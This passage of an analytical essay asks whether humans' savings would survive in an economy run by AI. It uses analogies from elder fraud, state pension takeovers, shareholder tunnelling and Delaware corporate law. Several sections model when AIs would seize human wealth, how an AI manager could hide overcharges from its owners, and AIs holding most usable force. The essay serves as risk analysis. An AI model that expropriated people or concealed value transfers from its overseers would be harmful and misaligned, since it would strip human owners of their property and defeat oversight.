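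GAO chose cases that had already led to a conviction or a finding of liability, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. According to the journalist Emily Gurnon, GAO said in 2016 that nobody knew how common abuse by guardians was nationally, partly because there was little data on how many older people had a guardian. CalMatters' *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* (2026) found that many of the safeguards against such abuse had fallen out of use.

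More figures are available on fraud by strangers. Novak (2026) reports in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that Americans aged 60 and over told the Federal Trade Commission they lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. Because most victims don't report their losses, the commission thinks the true figure was between about $13 billion and $120 billion. HousingWire reported that the FBI, which collects its own complaints about internet crime, recorded losses of $7.75 billion in the same age group, up 59 per cent in a year. The two counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some losses twice.

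Prosecutors handle only part of this. Williams (2026), in *DOJ*, reports that over the past year the Justice Department pursued nearly 350 elder fraud and abuse cases against 712 defendants accused of stealing or trying to steal nearly $4.8 billion. The department's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) listed 283 cases and $2.4 billion a year earlier.

These losses are terrible for the victims but small compared with what older people own. Baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold more than $85 trillion, about half of American household wealth. Even the commission's highest estimate is only about 0.14 per cent of that. But the losses are very uneven. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the 6 per cent of reporting victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70 per cent of the money.

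The woman with the index fund could probably live with a risk of this size. But the figures come from a country where banks, police and courts are all on the victim's side, even if they are slow. We can infer little from them about what happens when the government itself wants the money.

### When governments took over pension savings

In October 2008 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, announced that the state would take over the country's private pension funds. PBS's *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008) valued the funds at $30 billion, held in accounts belonging to 9.5 million people. She said the aim was to protect retirees from the financial crisis. An opposition leader, Elisa Carrió, accused the government of trying to "loot the funds of pensioners", according to MercoPress (2008). The Senate passed the bill a month later by 46 votes to 18.

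Mesa-Lago's *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina* explains that Argentina's pension reform law abolished individual accounts and moved everyone into a single public system in which today's workers pay for today's pensions. Savers got a guarantee of "equal or greater" benefits. By then the funds were worth about $23 billion, and the Associated Press's *Argentina Makes Pension Fund Takeover Official* (2008) noted that the government could spend the money as long as it paid pensions on time. The government also began collecting the 11 per cent of salary that savers had been paying into the funds.

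A leaked US embassy cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*, reported that 60 per cent of the funds' assets were already in federal government securities. For much of their savings, savers were therefore exchanging one government promise for another. They had reason to doubt the new one, because in 2001, according to Project Syndicate, an earlier government had forcibly rescheduled its debt to the same funds and converted it from dollars into pesos. Voters did not seem to hold the takeover against Fernández, who won re-election in 2011 with 54 per cent of the vote.

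In December 2010, Hungary passed a law that pressed savers to move their private pension accounts to the state. Anyone who kept a private account would stop earning a state pension, although their employer would still have to pay into the state system. By the deadline at the end of January, about 97 per cent of some three million savers had moved. The government received assets worth about 10 per cent of a year's national output. Savers regained full state pension rights, and those whose accounts had beaten inflation could take the difference in cash. Shortly before the law passed, Viktor Orbán's party had restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws. The party won another two-thirds majority in 2014.

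In February 2014 Poland took 51.5 per cent of every private pension account. It moved about 150 billion zloty (roughly $50 billion), mostly in government bonds, to the state insurance institution and cancelled the bonds. Savers got entries in a state account that grows with the economy. They could choose to send part of their future contributions to the private funds, but only about 2.5 million of some 16 million did. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld most of the law in 2015, ruling that compulsory contributions were public money, not the savers' private property. The governing party lost power that year, though for many other reasons too.

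Whether these takeovers were expropriation depends on whether the promised pensions turn out to be fair payment for the assets. All three governments took savings mainly from people who were still working and kept paying those who had already retired. The savers had millions of votes, but those votes protected monthly pensions better than the assets behind the pensions. If a state took over the woman's fund in the same way, she would notice no change in her income at first, but she would depend on the state to keep paying her when it no longer needed the public's work or support.

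### Votes, family and growing old

Retirees are an imperfect test of how people treat owners without power, because they vote. About three quarters of US citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 election, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. British pensioners abroad, whose votes count for less, offer a rough comparison. Britain raises the state pension every year for people who live at home, in the EU or in the US, but not for about 450,000 in countries such as Canada and Australia, who earned their pensions under the same rules. Until 2024, Britons lost the vote after 15 years abroad. The government says it raises pensions overseas only where the law or a treaty requires it, so votes aren't the whole explanation. Still, no recent government has tried to freeze pensions permanently for people living in Britain.

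Children can't vote, but their parents can, and most parents care about them. Family affection alone is not a reliable safeguard, though. In 2017 a court in Washington, D.C. put Linda Laird and her parents in charge of the affairs of her grandmother, who was 81 and severely impaired. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026), Laird and her father took more than $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts and some of her Social Security benefits. Laird spent the money on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets. A jury convicted her in August 2026, almost nine years after the appointment.

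People may also protect the weak because they expect to be weak themselves one day. Medieval English law is a good test of this because it treated two groups of mentally incapable landowners differently. The *Prerogativa Regis* let the king keep the income from the land of anyone who had been incapable since birth, as long as he supported them and passed the land to their heirs. If a landowner lost his reason later in life, the king had to look after the land and save any surplus for his recovery. The difference is consistent with self-interest, since landowners could still lose their reason but knew they had not been incapable since birth.

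Self-interest could well explain this distinction, but so could the risk that a landowner who recovered would demand his money back. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that juries rarely found anyone incapable from birth, which suggests that sympathy for the families softened the rule. Under a similar rule, the woman would be in the less protected group, because an AI can't become human.

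A selfish adult won't be a child again, so having been one gives him no reason to protect children. He may expect to leave children behind, but medieval landowners expected the same, and for centuries the Crown still took the income from many fatherless heirs' land until they came of age. Parliament abolished the practice in 1660 and gave the king a tax on drink to replace the income. Unlike retirees, children also gain power as they age. In England the time limit for most lawsuits doesn't start to run until the victim turns 18, so a trustee who robs a ten-year-old may face a lawsuit from her a decade later.

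### A promise passed between generations

Economists use overlapping-generations games to study how selfish people might protect the old. In these games, each generation works and then retires while the next one is working. In *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?* (1975), Peter Hammond showed that the young can have a selfish reason to support the old if the next generation will support only those who did so. Jacques Crémer applied the idea to firms in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986). Workers about to leave have no reason to make an effort, but younger workers do, because the firm can still reward them later. Michihiro Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) proved that if generations overlap for long enough and people are patient, such arrangements can support almost any outcome that leaves everyone better off than the worst the others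 could force on them.

Suppose the working generation can rob the retired and gain 2, and that its members' own holdings will later be worth 100 to them. If it robs the retired, the next generation will rob it in turn. If it leaves them alone, the next generation will do the same. Let δ be the discount factor between working life and retirement and q the chance that someone will need this protection. Leaving the retired alone pays if

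q × δ × 100 ≥ 2.

With a discount factor of 0.5, q has to be at least 4 per cent. That factor is equivalent to a discount rate of 2 per cent a year over about 35 years.

So the promise can hold even if most people expect never to need it, provided that those who rob the retired lose their own protection. If robbing the retired raised their own chance of being robbed later by only 10 percentage points, q would have to be at least 40 per cent for the promise to hold.

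The promise fails if everyone knows that some future generation will never retire. Suppose the tenth generation won't. It has no reason to respect the ninth generation's holdings, so it takes them. The ninth knows it will lose its holdings however it behaves, so it might as well take the eighth's. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so even the first has no reason to behave well.

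Suspicion alone does much less damage. Suppose a generation is certain to retire but thinks there is a chance x that the next one will rob it however it behaves. It still gains by keeping the promise as long as (1 − x) × 50 is at least 2, so x can be as high as 96 per cent.

The promise also does not protect people whom a generation can rob without losing its own protection. Chile's military government replaced most workers' state pensions with private accounts in 1981, but left the armed forces in their old scheme. The officers would grow old too, but their own pensions did not depend on how the new accounts turned out. The human rulers of a state that commanded AI could protect their own old age in the same way.

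### AIs that newer models replace

Dwarkesh suggests that AIs might support humans much as American workers support the old. He estimates that someone with a six-figure income pays about a fifth of it to older people, mainly because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. This explains why each worker pays, but not why workers, who outnumber the retired, don't vote to stop paying. Part of the reason is that most workers expect to retire themselves. AIs would need a similar reason to keep paying humans.

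Guive thinks the prospect of becoming obsolete would give AIs a reason to respect the property of retired owners. In the AXRP interview he said that "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is a bad rule for anyone who plans to retire. Fast progress would strengthen this argument, because a model that expects to be obsolete in a couple of years would discount its later holdings much less than a young worker discounts her pension. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would respect retired owners' property if it had just over a 2 per cent chance of becoming one.

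At present, when an AI model is retired, the company stops offering it, and the model has no savings. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as it exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released. It also said it would interview models before withdrawing them. These commitments may matter to the models, but they don't give the models any property to protect.

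Guive's argument also depends on AIs continuing to become obsolete. Filan thought this plausible, but suggested that engineers might one day run out of ways to make better use of each atom. The best possible AIs would then never need protection, and earlier models that foresaw this could stop expecting to be protected themselves. Guive replied that much of economic progress comes from better ways of managing people, which might continue after scientific progress had ended.

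He added that tastes change even without progress. The AIs that are best at making Silly Bandz, the animal-shaped rubber bracelets of his childhood, might lose out when slap bracelets come into fashion. For his argument to work, the chance of becoming obsolete only has to stay above a few per cent. But an AI that can do many kinds of work could move to another job when fashions change, so it might never be idle for long.

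Upgrades are a bigger problem for the argument, because they could keep old models useful while progress continues. Guive asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI for easy upgrading from the start. Brains didn't evolve that way, and a digital copy of one would have the same drawback. He acknowledged that so far AIs have mainly become bigger and more confusing, which doesn't make them easier to upgrade.

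An AI might prefer to retire with its savings if an upgrade would change its goals, because it might feel that it was handing the savings to a stranger. If its goals carry over, the AI can keep working or leave everything to a successor that shares those goals, so it would lose nothing under a rule against idle owners.

Guive's suggestion that AIs might want to retire while they were still useful is more speculative. Filan pointed out that people retire because they get worse at their jobs, and that anyone building an AI to work would prefer one that didn't want to stop. Guive agreed, but thought an AI might work harder if it looked forward to enjoying its wealth, like a start-up founder who dreams of sailing round the world. He was also reluctant to use human retirees as an analogy, because people have special norms about the old.

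Even if AIs promised to protect one another in retirement, they would still have to decide whether the promise included humans. They could regard humans as the first retired generation, which built the machines and then stopped working, so that robbing them would break the promise. They could also limit the promise to AIs, and their own savings would be just as safe. Or they might let owners keep only what they had earned by working. A retired AI would then be safe, and the woman could keep her savings from wages, but children born after the last human jobs disappeared would have no right to inherit them.

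## Minority shareholders and firms run by others

The people who run the companies in the woman's index fund could shortchange her today without taking any of her shares. She has no say in their decisions and knows only what the companies publish. If AI systems replaced the human managers tomorrow, her legal position would stay the same. Minority shareholders, who own part of a company that someone else controls, are therefore the closest present-day parallel to humans living off shares in AI-run firms.

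In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the gap between ownership and control in American companies with so many small owners that the managers could largely do as they liked. *Investor protection and corporate governance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) explains that in most countries a family or the state controls even the largest companies, and the main conflict is between that controller and the other shareholders. It adds that outside investors are easier to mistreat than employees or suppliers, who remain useful to the company after investors have handed over their money. This is the leverage argument on a small scale, yet millions of people with no say in a company still receive their dividends.

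### How a controller takes value without taking shares

Tunnelling is the transfer of a company's assets or profits to whoever controls it. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces the word to the Czech Republic, where controllers emptied companies as if through an underground tunnel. A controller can sell things to the company at inflated prices, buy from it too cheaply, borrow against its assets or take business opportunities that belonged to it. He can also enlarge his stake at the other shareholders' expense, for example by having the company sell him new shares at a low price.

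Suppose a controller owns 30 per cent of a company and all of a warehouse worth 50. He has the company buy the warehouse for 100, so the company loses 50.

| | Gain on the warehouse | Share of the company's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (30%) | +50 | −15 | +35 |
| Other shareholders (70%) | 0 | −35 | −35 |

Shareholders have as many shares as before, but each share is worth less. A holder of 0.1 per cent of the company has lost 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

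A controlling shareholder gains from an overpriced sale between two of his companies if he owns more of the seller than of the buyer. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), in *The law and economics of self-dealing*, give the example of a Mr James, who owns 60 per cent of the buyer and 90 per cent of the seller. Moving $100 from the buyer to the seller costs him $60 and brings him $90. If he owned the same fraction of both, he would gain nothing.

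Law can protect small shareholders by making tunnelling wasteful. La Porta and colleagues describe controllers who have to set up intermediary companies to hide the transfers, which uses up some of the money. If a controller owns a fraction a of the company and receives only a fraction k of the money taken out, he gains only if k is greater than a. A controller with 30 per cent of the shares would stop once hiding the transfer wasted more than 70 per cent of it, and one with 60 per cent would stop once it wasted more than 40 per cent. An AI manager that owned no shares would gain as long as any of the money reached it.

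Controllers can also run companies in which they have invested very little. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, describe pyramids, in which a family controls one company, which controls another, and so on. With a chain of three 51 per cent stakes, the family controls the bottom company but bears only about 13 per cent of its losses.

### Tunnelling that courts allowed

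Much of what controlling shareholders do to benefit themselves at the minority's expense is legal. Johnson and colleagues describe a French company, SARL Peronnet, whose controlling family set up a second company that only family members owned. The second company borrowed money to build a warehouse and leased it to the first, whose rent repaid the loan. A minority shareholder complained that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the first company. The court ruled for the family without considering whether the rent was fair, because the warehouse had a legitimate business purpose and the first company's sales had grown.

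A Belgian court was nearly as lenient with Flambo, a French company that controlled Barro, a Belgian one. The minority shareholders said Flambo had withdrawn a large sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it, diverted one of Barro's contracts and made Barro buy new Flambo shares. The court accepted that a subsidiary may support its parent as long as it isn't in danger of bankruptcy. It barred further transfers unless a judge reviewed them, but ordered no compensation for the earlier ones.

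Volkswagen, which owned 75 per cent of Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, a price based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14 per cent stake. Germany's highest civil court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, on the grounds that Volkswagen owed him no duty of loyalty.

Johnson and colleagues chose these cases because legal experts considered them typical of how the courts interpreted the law. The cases therefore show what the courts let controlling shareholders do, but not how often shareholders tried it. The researchers think courts in common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, would have been more suspicious, because judges there apply a broad duty of loyalty and can ask whether a deal was fair even if no statute forbids it.

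### How much controllers take

La Porta and colleagues scored shareholders' rights in 49 countries from 0 to 6, giving points for rules such as letting shareholders vote by post or giving oppressed minorities a legal remedy. Common-law countries averaged 4.00 and countries with French-style civil law averaged 2.33. Other work by the group found that countries with stronger protection had larger stock markets.

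The index contained many errors. *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (Spamann, 2008) rechecked the laws and corrected the scores of 33 out of 46 countries. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. The corrected index showed neither a common-law advantage nor a link with market size. Djankov and colleagues acknowledged earlier criticism of this kind and built a new measure around a single deal. They asked lawyers in 72 countries what Mr James would have to do before one of his companies could buy the other's unused trucks. Shareholders with no stake in the deal would have to approve it in 48 per cent of common-law countries but only 16 per cent of civil-law ones. The new measure predicted stock-market development better than the old index, though it covers what the law requires and not what judges do.

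In *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) looked directly for missing profits in Indian company accounts. They had about 18,600 annual accounts for 1989 to 1999, about 40 per cent of them from companies in business groups, which were usually under one family's control. They predicted each company's profits from the performance of its industry. When predicted profit rose by 1 rupee, reported profit rose by about 1.05 rupees in independent companies but only about 0.75 in group companies.

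The shortfall was larger where the directors, who are often members of the controlling family or its friends, owned few shares. More than a quarter of each extra rupee disappeared from these companies, and the economists estimate that about 60 per cent of the missing money went to other companies in the group. Extra profits did not spread this way from companies where the directors owned many shares. If the families had only been helping whichever company was in trouble, money should have flowed in both directions.

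*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) summarises a later study that disputes this. The study took account of companies' different business strategies, which affect how they respond to a good year, and found that Indian groups were not tunnelling on average. Some controllers have certainly tunnelled, but this method may not measure how much.

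Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, measured how much extra buyers paid for control of a company. In 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53 per cent of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share, when other investors were paying 363. They paid a premium of 40 per cent on the shares they bought, which equalled about 21 per cent of the value of all the company's shares. Across 412 such sales in 39 countries, this second figure averaged 14 per cent, ranging from −4 per cent in Japan to 65 per cent in Brazil.

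If these premiums measure everything that controllers keep for themselves, a Brazilian controller kept about 39 per cent of the company's total value (0.65/1.65), the average controller about 12 per cent, and an American controller about 2 per cent. Some of the premium may reflect benefits that take nothing from other shareholders, such as the pleasure of being in charge. But even in Brazil, all shareholders, including the controller, shared the other 61 per cent in proportion to their holdings. In France, control was worth 3 per cent or less despite the Peronnet ruling, so lenient courts do not always lead to heavy tunnelling.

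Companies from countries with strong shareholder rights paid less for control than other foreign buyers. Dyck and Zingales warn that control may therefore pass to owners from the countries with the weakest shareholder rights, because they expect to extract the most value. For the same reason, an AI-run firm that was unusually good at extracting value could outbid everyone else.

### What protects small shareholders

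The duty of loyalty is useful only if somebody enforces it, and no small holder would sue over a loss of 0.05. Class actions solve this by combining many shareholders' claims into one. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In both kinds of suit the lawyers take a share of the money, so they have a reason to look for cases. In 2005 Southern Peru Copper bought a mining company from its own controlling shareholder, Grupo México. A Delaware judge later found that Southern Peru had overpaid by more than $1 billion and ordered Grupo México to pay back about $2 billion, including interest. The lawyers who brought the case received more than $300 million.

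Disclosure can stop a bad deal before it goes through. In Britain, Mr James would have had to tell the other shareholders about his interest. After an independent adviser had reviewed the price, he would have needed their approval in a vote he couldn't take part in. In Italy, directors with no stake in the deal could approve it, but Djankov and colleagues note that these directors owed their seats to Mr James.

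Dyck and Zingales found that newspaper circulation and tax compliance explained at least as much of the difference between countries as shareholder law did. Controllers may not want to see their deals in the press. Tax inspectors, like minority shareholders, want to know a company's true profits, and the inspectors can challenge a sale to the controller's offshore company at an artificially low price. The government does this to collect its own revenue, so minority shareholders benefit from this work but have no leverage over the inspectors.

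Controllers also treat investors better when they hope to sell more shares. Like the government that leaves a foreign mine alone to attract more investment, they have this incentive only while they want something from investors. La Porta and colleagues explain that in countries with weak protection, controllers may treat investors well until the company's prospects worsen and then start taking more. This could be why, in the Asian crisis of 1997–98, measures of investor protection and law enforcement were better predictors of how far markets fell than the economic variables that people first blamed. That research covered only 25 countries, and other differences between them could also explain the result.

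### If AI-run firms no longer needed human savings

AI-run firms might pay for new factories out of their profits or raise the money from other AIs. They would then have no reason to worry about their reputation with human savers. Human shareholders could still be protected. In most years since the mid-1980s, large US companies as a group have bought back more shares than they have sold, yet control of a US company is worth very little, which suggests that those in control take little from other shareholders. Courts, lawyers and tax inspectors can evidently provide much of the protection even when companies have little need for new money. But American managers also hold a lot of shares in their own companies, and AI managers might not.

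Disclosure could become more useful, because the woman's AI assistant could read every contract a company published. But Dyck and Zingales point out that a controller can keep value for himself only when nobody can prove it in court. Experts can honestly disagree about the fair price of a part or a service, and small overcharges can add up. If a firm buys 10,000 worth of computing power a year from its manager's allies and pays 2 per cent too much, it loses 200. An AI manager could spread the overcharge over millions of transactions that each looked reasonable.

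A minority shareholder could still rely on lawsuits as long as judges could follow the evidence and make the firm pay. Tax inspectors would also still help protect her if the government taxed profits and could audit the firms.

Her best hope may be that AIs become minority shareholders too. An AI with 2 per cent of another AI's firm would be as vulnerable to tunnelling as she is. If the firm had to pay the same dividend on every share, any rule that protected the AI would also benefit her. But an AI investor with something to offer might negotiate a better deal, as the bank did with its Audi shares, and leave her with whatever the firm chose to pay.

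### Delaware rewrites its rules

The rules that protect shareholders can change after people have invested. About two thirds of the 500 largest US companies have their legal home in Delaware, wherever they operate, and the state depends heavily on the fees they pay. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package of about $56 billion that Tesla had awarded its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. Other companies left for Texas or Nevada, and several more considered leaving.

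Companies also disliked the Delaware Supreme Court's 2024 Match Group decision. Under that decision, if a controlling shareholder stood to gain from a deal in a way other shareholders didn't, judges would review whether the deal was fair unless both a committee of independent directors and the other shareholders had approved it. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, as an attempt to restore predictability after such rulings.

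Under the new law, either approval is enough unless the deal takes the company private, with the controller buying out everyone else (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*). If a deal qualifies, shareholders can't win damages or have a court block or reverse it (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). The law also changed shareholders' access to company records, which they often need to find out whether they have a case. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller unless he can choose most of the board. The man with the warehouse owns 30 per cent, so he could escape the rules for controllers, though he would still have duties to the company if he were a director.

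Some academics objected that the law took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives to the state's business court. Shareholders then challenged it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 27 February 2026. Two months earlier, the same court had restored Musk's pay package. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues see these decisions as part of an effort to protect the state's reputation among companies that might leave.

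Supporters of Delaware's safe harbor argue that companies need to know in advance which deals are safe from lawsuits. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) makes this case, though law firms like Debevoise advise many of the companies that benefit. Some deals with a controlling shareholder are good for everyone, and suits against them can cost shareholders more than they recover. Minority shareholders might also be worse off if companies left Delaware for a state like Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies refuse derivative suits from anyone who owns less than 3 per cent of the shares, a threshold of $30 billion in a company worth $1 trillion.

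The main argument against the law is that a committee of directors may not be independent enough to replace the other shareholders' vote. The law moves Delaware closer to the Italian arrangement that Djankov and colleagues criticised. Southern Peru had a committee too, and the judge found that it had persuaded itself to accept Grupo México's price instead of bargaining. Today the shareholders would probably also have to show that the committee's members had a stake in the deal, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent. The law is too recent for anyone to know whether controllers have begun to take more.

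I think the critics have the stronger case where small holders are concerned, because the threat to leave came from companies' boards and controllers.

The small shareholders could make no comparable threat. An AI-run firm with no staff or offices could change its legal home even more easily, and states that wanted its fees would have reason to please whoever chose where it went. Investors can resist by paying less for shares in companies with weak shareholder protections, but this only puts pressure on companies that still want to sell them shares.

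### Human controllers and human courts

Every controller in these studies was a person or answered to people. Grupo México's owners had money that a judge could order them to repay. Controllers who commit fraud can go to prison, and most care about their reputations. An AI manager with no property, no body and no social life might not be deterred by any of this. But if its owners noticed the problem in time and still had the power to act, they could retrain it or switch it off, which they can't do to a human manager.

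For now, Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues point out, so an AI could run a company there only under a human board. But directors who couldn't follow what the AI was doing would be in much the same position as the woman, relying on reports from the manager they were supposed to supervise.

An even bigger difference is that in all these cases a judge could send officials to collect the money, and the controller had no army to stop them. The low value of control in the United States shows that owners can be fairly safe from a manager who knows far more than they do, if somebody stronger than the manager enforces the rules. If AI agents held most usable force, collecting on a judgment against an AI-run firm would depend on whether other agents were willing to enforce it.

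Company law offers even less protection from a human-led state that commands AI, because the state makes and enforces that law. Senate Bill 21 applied to deals that controllers had already made, unless shareholders had sued by mid-February 2025. Challengers argued that the legislature could not cancel shareholders' existing claims, but the court disagreed.

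## Whether small holdings are safer

A small shareholder is easy to cheat, partly because her loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. But a thief also gains less from taking a small holding. If humans end up owning only a tiny share of the world's wealth, AI agents might not think it worth taking.

Guive says his argument works only if AIs would lose more by switching to new rules than they would gain. The most they could gain by excluding humans is what humans own, and dilution alone could reduce that to a very small share of the world's wealth without making anyone poor. If the world's wealth grew ten-thousandfold and humans kept 0.01 per cent of it, they would together own as much as the whole world does today.

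### How much extra risk would outweigh the gain

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest, 1 − h. Every asset pays a steady income. AIs discount future income at a yearly rate r, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/r today. If AIs seize everything humans own, they will have all the wealth, but the precedent will raise every owner's yearly risk of losing its assets by x. This added risk reduces the value of an income just as a higher discount rate would, so 1 a year forever will be worth only 1/(r + x).

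If all the world's assets together earn 1 a year, the AIs' share is worth (1 − h)/r if they leave humans alone and 1/(r + x) if they don't. Seizure does not pay if

1/(r + x) < (1 − h)/r,

which simplifies to

x > rh/(1 − h).

With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the break-even points are:

| Human share of wealth | Extra yearly risk above which seizure does not pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 percentage points |
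| 1% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 percentage points |

If humans owned 1 per cent of all assets, a seizure that added 1 in 2,000 to each AI's yearly chance of losing its own assets would leave the AIs worse off. If humans owned 0.01 per cent, an extra 1 in 200,000 chance would be enough. Smaller risks would deter AIs that were more patient. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, these figures fall to a fifth of their size.

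The figures make human property look slightly safer than it is, because when one AI robs another, AIs as a group still own the asset. The group loses only what robbers destroy and what owners don't build for fear of being robbed. If a quarter of the value at risk were lost in these ways, x would have to be four times as high, which is still only 0.002 percentage points for a human share of 0.01 per cent.

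By the same reasoning, large claims are in more danger than small ones. *Dos Capital* questions whether anyone's property rights would last on the scale of owning galaxies, but the woman with the index fund has a much smaller claim.

### When a smaller theft causes less alarm

The break-even formula makes small holdings look safe only if x stays the same as h shrinks. But x may change too, because a smaller robbery may frighten other owners less.

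Suppose the alarm is proportional to the amount taken. If seizing 10 per cent of the world's wealth adds 0.4 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk, seizing 1 per cent adds 0.04. Both are below the break-even points in the table, so AIs gain from seizure either way, and becoming poorer has not made humans safer. If alarm falls faster than the amount taken, becoming poorer makes humans less safe. For example, suppose seizing 10 per cent adds one percentage point, which is enough to deter AIs, but seizing 1 per cent adds only 0.01. AIs would then seize humans' wealth only after humans had become poorer.

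The principle behind taking property sometimes alarms people more than the amount taken. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, force Susette Kelo and some of her neighbours to sell their homes for a private development. Only a few modest houses were at stake, and the city had to pay for them, yet more than 40 states later changed their laws on forced purchases. Millions of Americans owned houses like Kelo's and could imagine a developer wanting theirs. AIs would have less in common with Kelo, so a similar case might alarm them less.

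A small theft can also reveal more than a large one. If AIs stole half the world's wealth from humans, onlookers might think the temptation had been exceptional. If they stole only 0.01 per cent, they would show that they were willing to break the rules for almost nothing. That inference is weaker if onlookers think the AIs never regarded humans as owners.

### A taker acting alone

The formula treats AIs as a group that shares both the gain and the damage. But an individual AI that robs humans keeps everything it takes and bears only part of the damage.

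Suppose this AI owns a share s of all wealth. Before the robbery its assets are worth s/r, and afterwards they are worth (s + h)/(r + x). The robbery does not pay if

x > rh/s.

With the same discount rate of 5 per cent, x would have to be above these levels:

| Human share | All AIs together | One AI with 10% of wealth | One AI with 0.1% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 points | 5 points | over 100 points |
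| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 50 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 points | 0.005 points | 0.5 points |

Human holdings that are a small share of the world's wealth may still be much larger than the wealth of an AI that could take them. If humans own 1 per cent, an AI with 0.1 per cent can become eleven times as rich by taking it all. Even if the robbery added 10 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk, which would be disastrous for AIs as a group, the robber would still be better off.

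An AI with a large fortune has more to lose if property becomes insecure, but it is also harder to stop. A poor AI has less to lose, but it probably needs accomplices, who would want a share.

Other AIs would have good reason to stop an AI from robbing humans. If the robbery raised everyone's yearly risk of losing their property by one percentage point, it would reduce the value of all assets by about a sixth, far more than the 1 per cent that humans own. AIs could therefore justify spending more to protect human property than it was worth. But they might find it cheaper to protect only one another's property.

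A ruler who commands all the machines and owns nearly everything bears almost all of the damage from seizing property. But if no independent owners remain and no one can overthrow him, there may be hardly any damage. If so, he gains by taking any share that is worth more than the effort of taking it. If he still depends on a few supporters, he may also want something to give them, and one per cent of a country's wealth would make a hundred generals extremely rich.

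### Small holdings that are cheap to take or badly wanted

Robbing people takes effort even when they can't resist, and this can protect small owners. Britain doesn't require businesses with yearly sales below about £90,000 to charge value-added tax, partly because collecting it from very small firms would cost too much for the revenue it raised. A thief who had to visit every owner would ignore the poorest for the same reason.

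The woman's fund does not have this protection. A single company, Cede & Co., is the registered holder of most shares in American public companies, on behalf of banks and brokers. Someone who controlled the records could cancel millions of small holdings about as easily as one large one. Her flat is a little safer, since somebody would have to evict her. AI also makes it cheaper to track small amounts, so fewer holdings would be too small to be worth taking.

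A holding can also be small in total value and still include something a particular taker badly wants. If AIs need a small owner's land for a power station, they could offer to buy it, and competition between them might get the owner a good price. But an AI willing to steal would compare the cost of stealing the land with that price, not with the world's total wealth.

The Osage, an Indigenous nation with a little over 2,000 enrolled members, became a target in this way. In the 1870s they moved to rocky land in what is now Oklahoma, partly because they thought white settlers wouldn't want it. Prospectors later found oil there, and in 1923 the nation received more than $30 million in oil income. This was a tiny part of American income but a fortune to the people living nearby. Congress had required many Osage to have guardians, often local white businessmen and lawyers, until they could prove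 themselves competent, and some guardians stole from them. Other people murdered Osage to inherit their oil income, sometimes after marrying into their families. The killers were individuals who kept what they stole, so their profit didn't depend on how wealthy America was as a whole.

### Whether an AI would spare Earth its sunlight

People have also argued about a much smaller share, the part of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Some effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, think superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky argued against this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a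 gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for the same fraction of his $170 billion, about $77, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because he could easily afford it.

Yudkowsky thinks human survival depends on whether an AI cares about people, not on the size of the solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even in a small solar system, while one that didn't care would rather have the extra energy.

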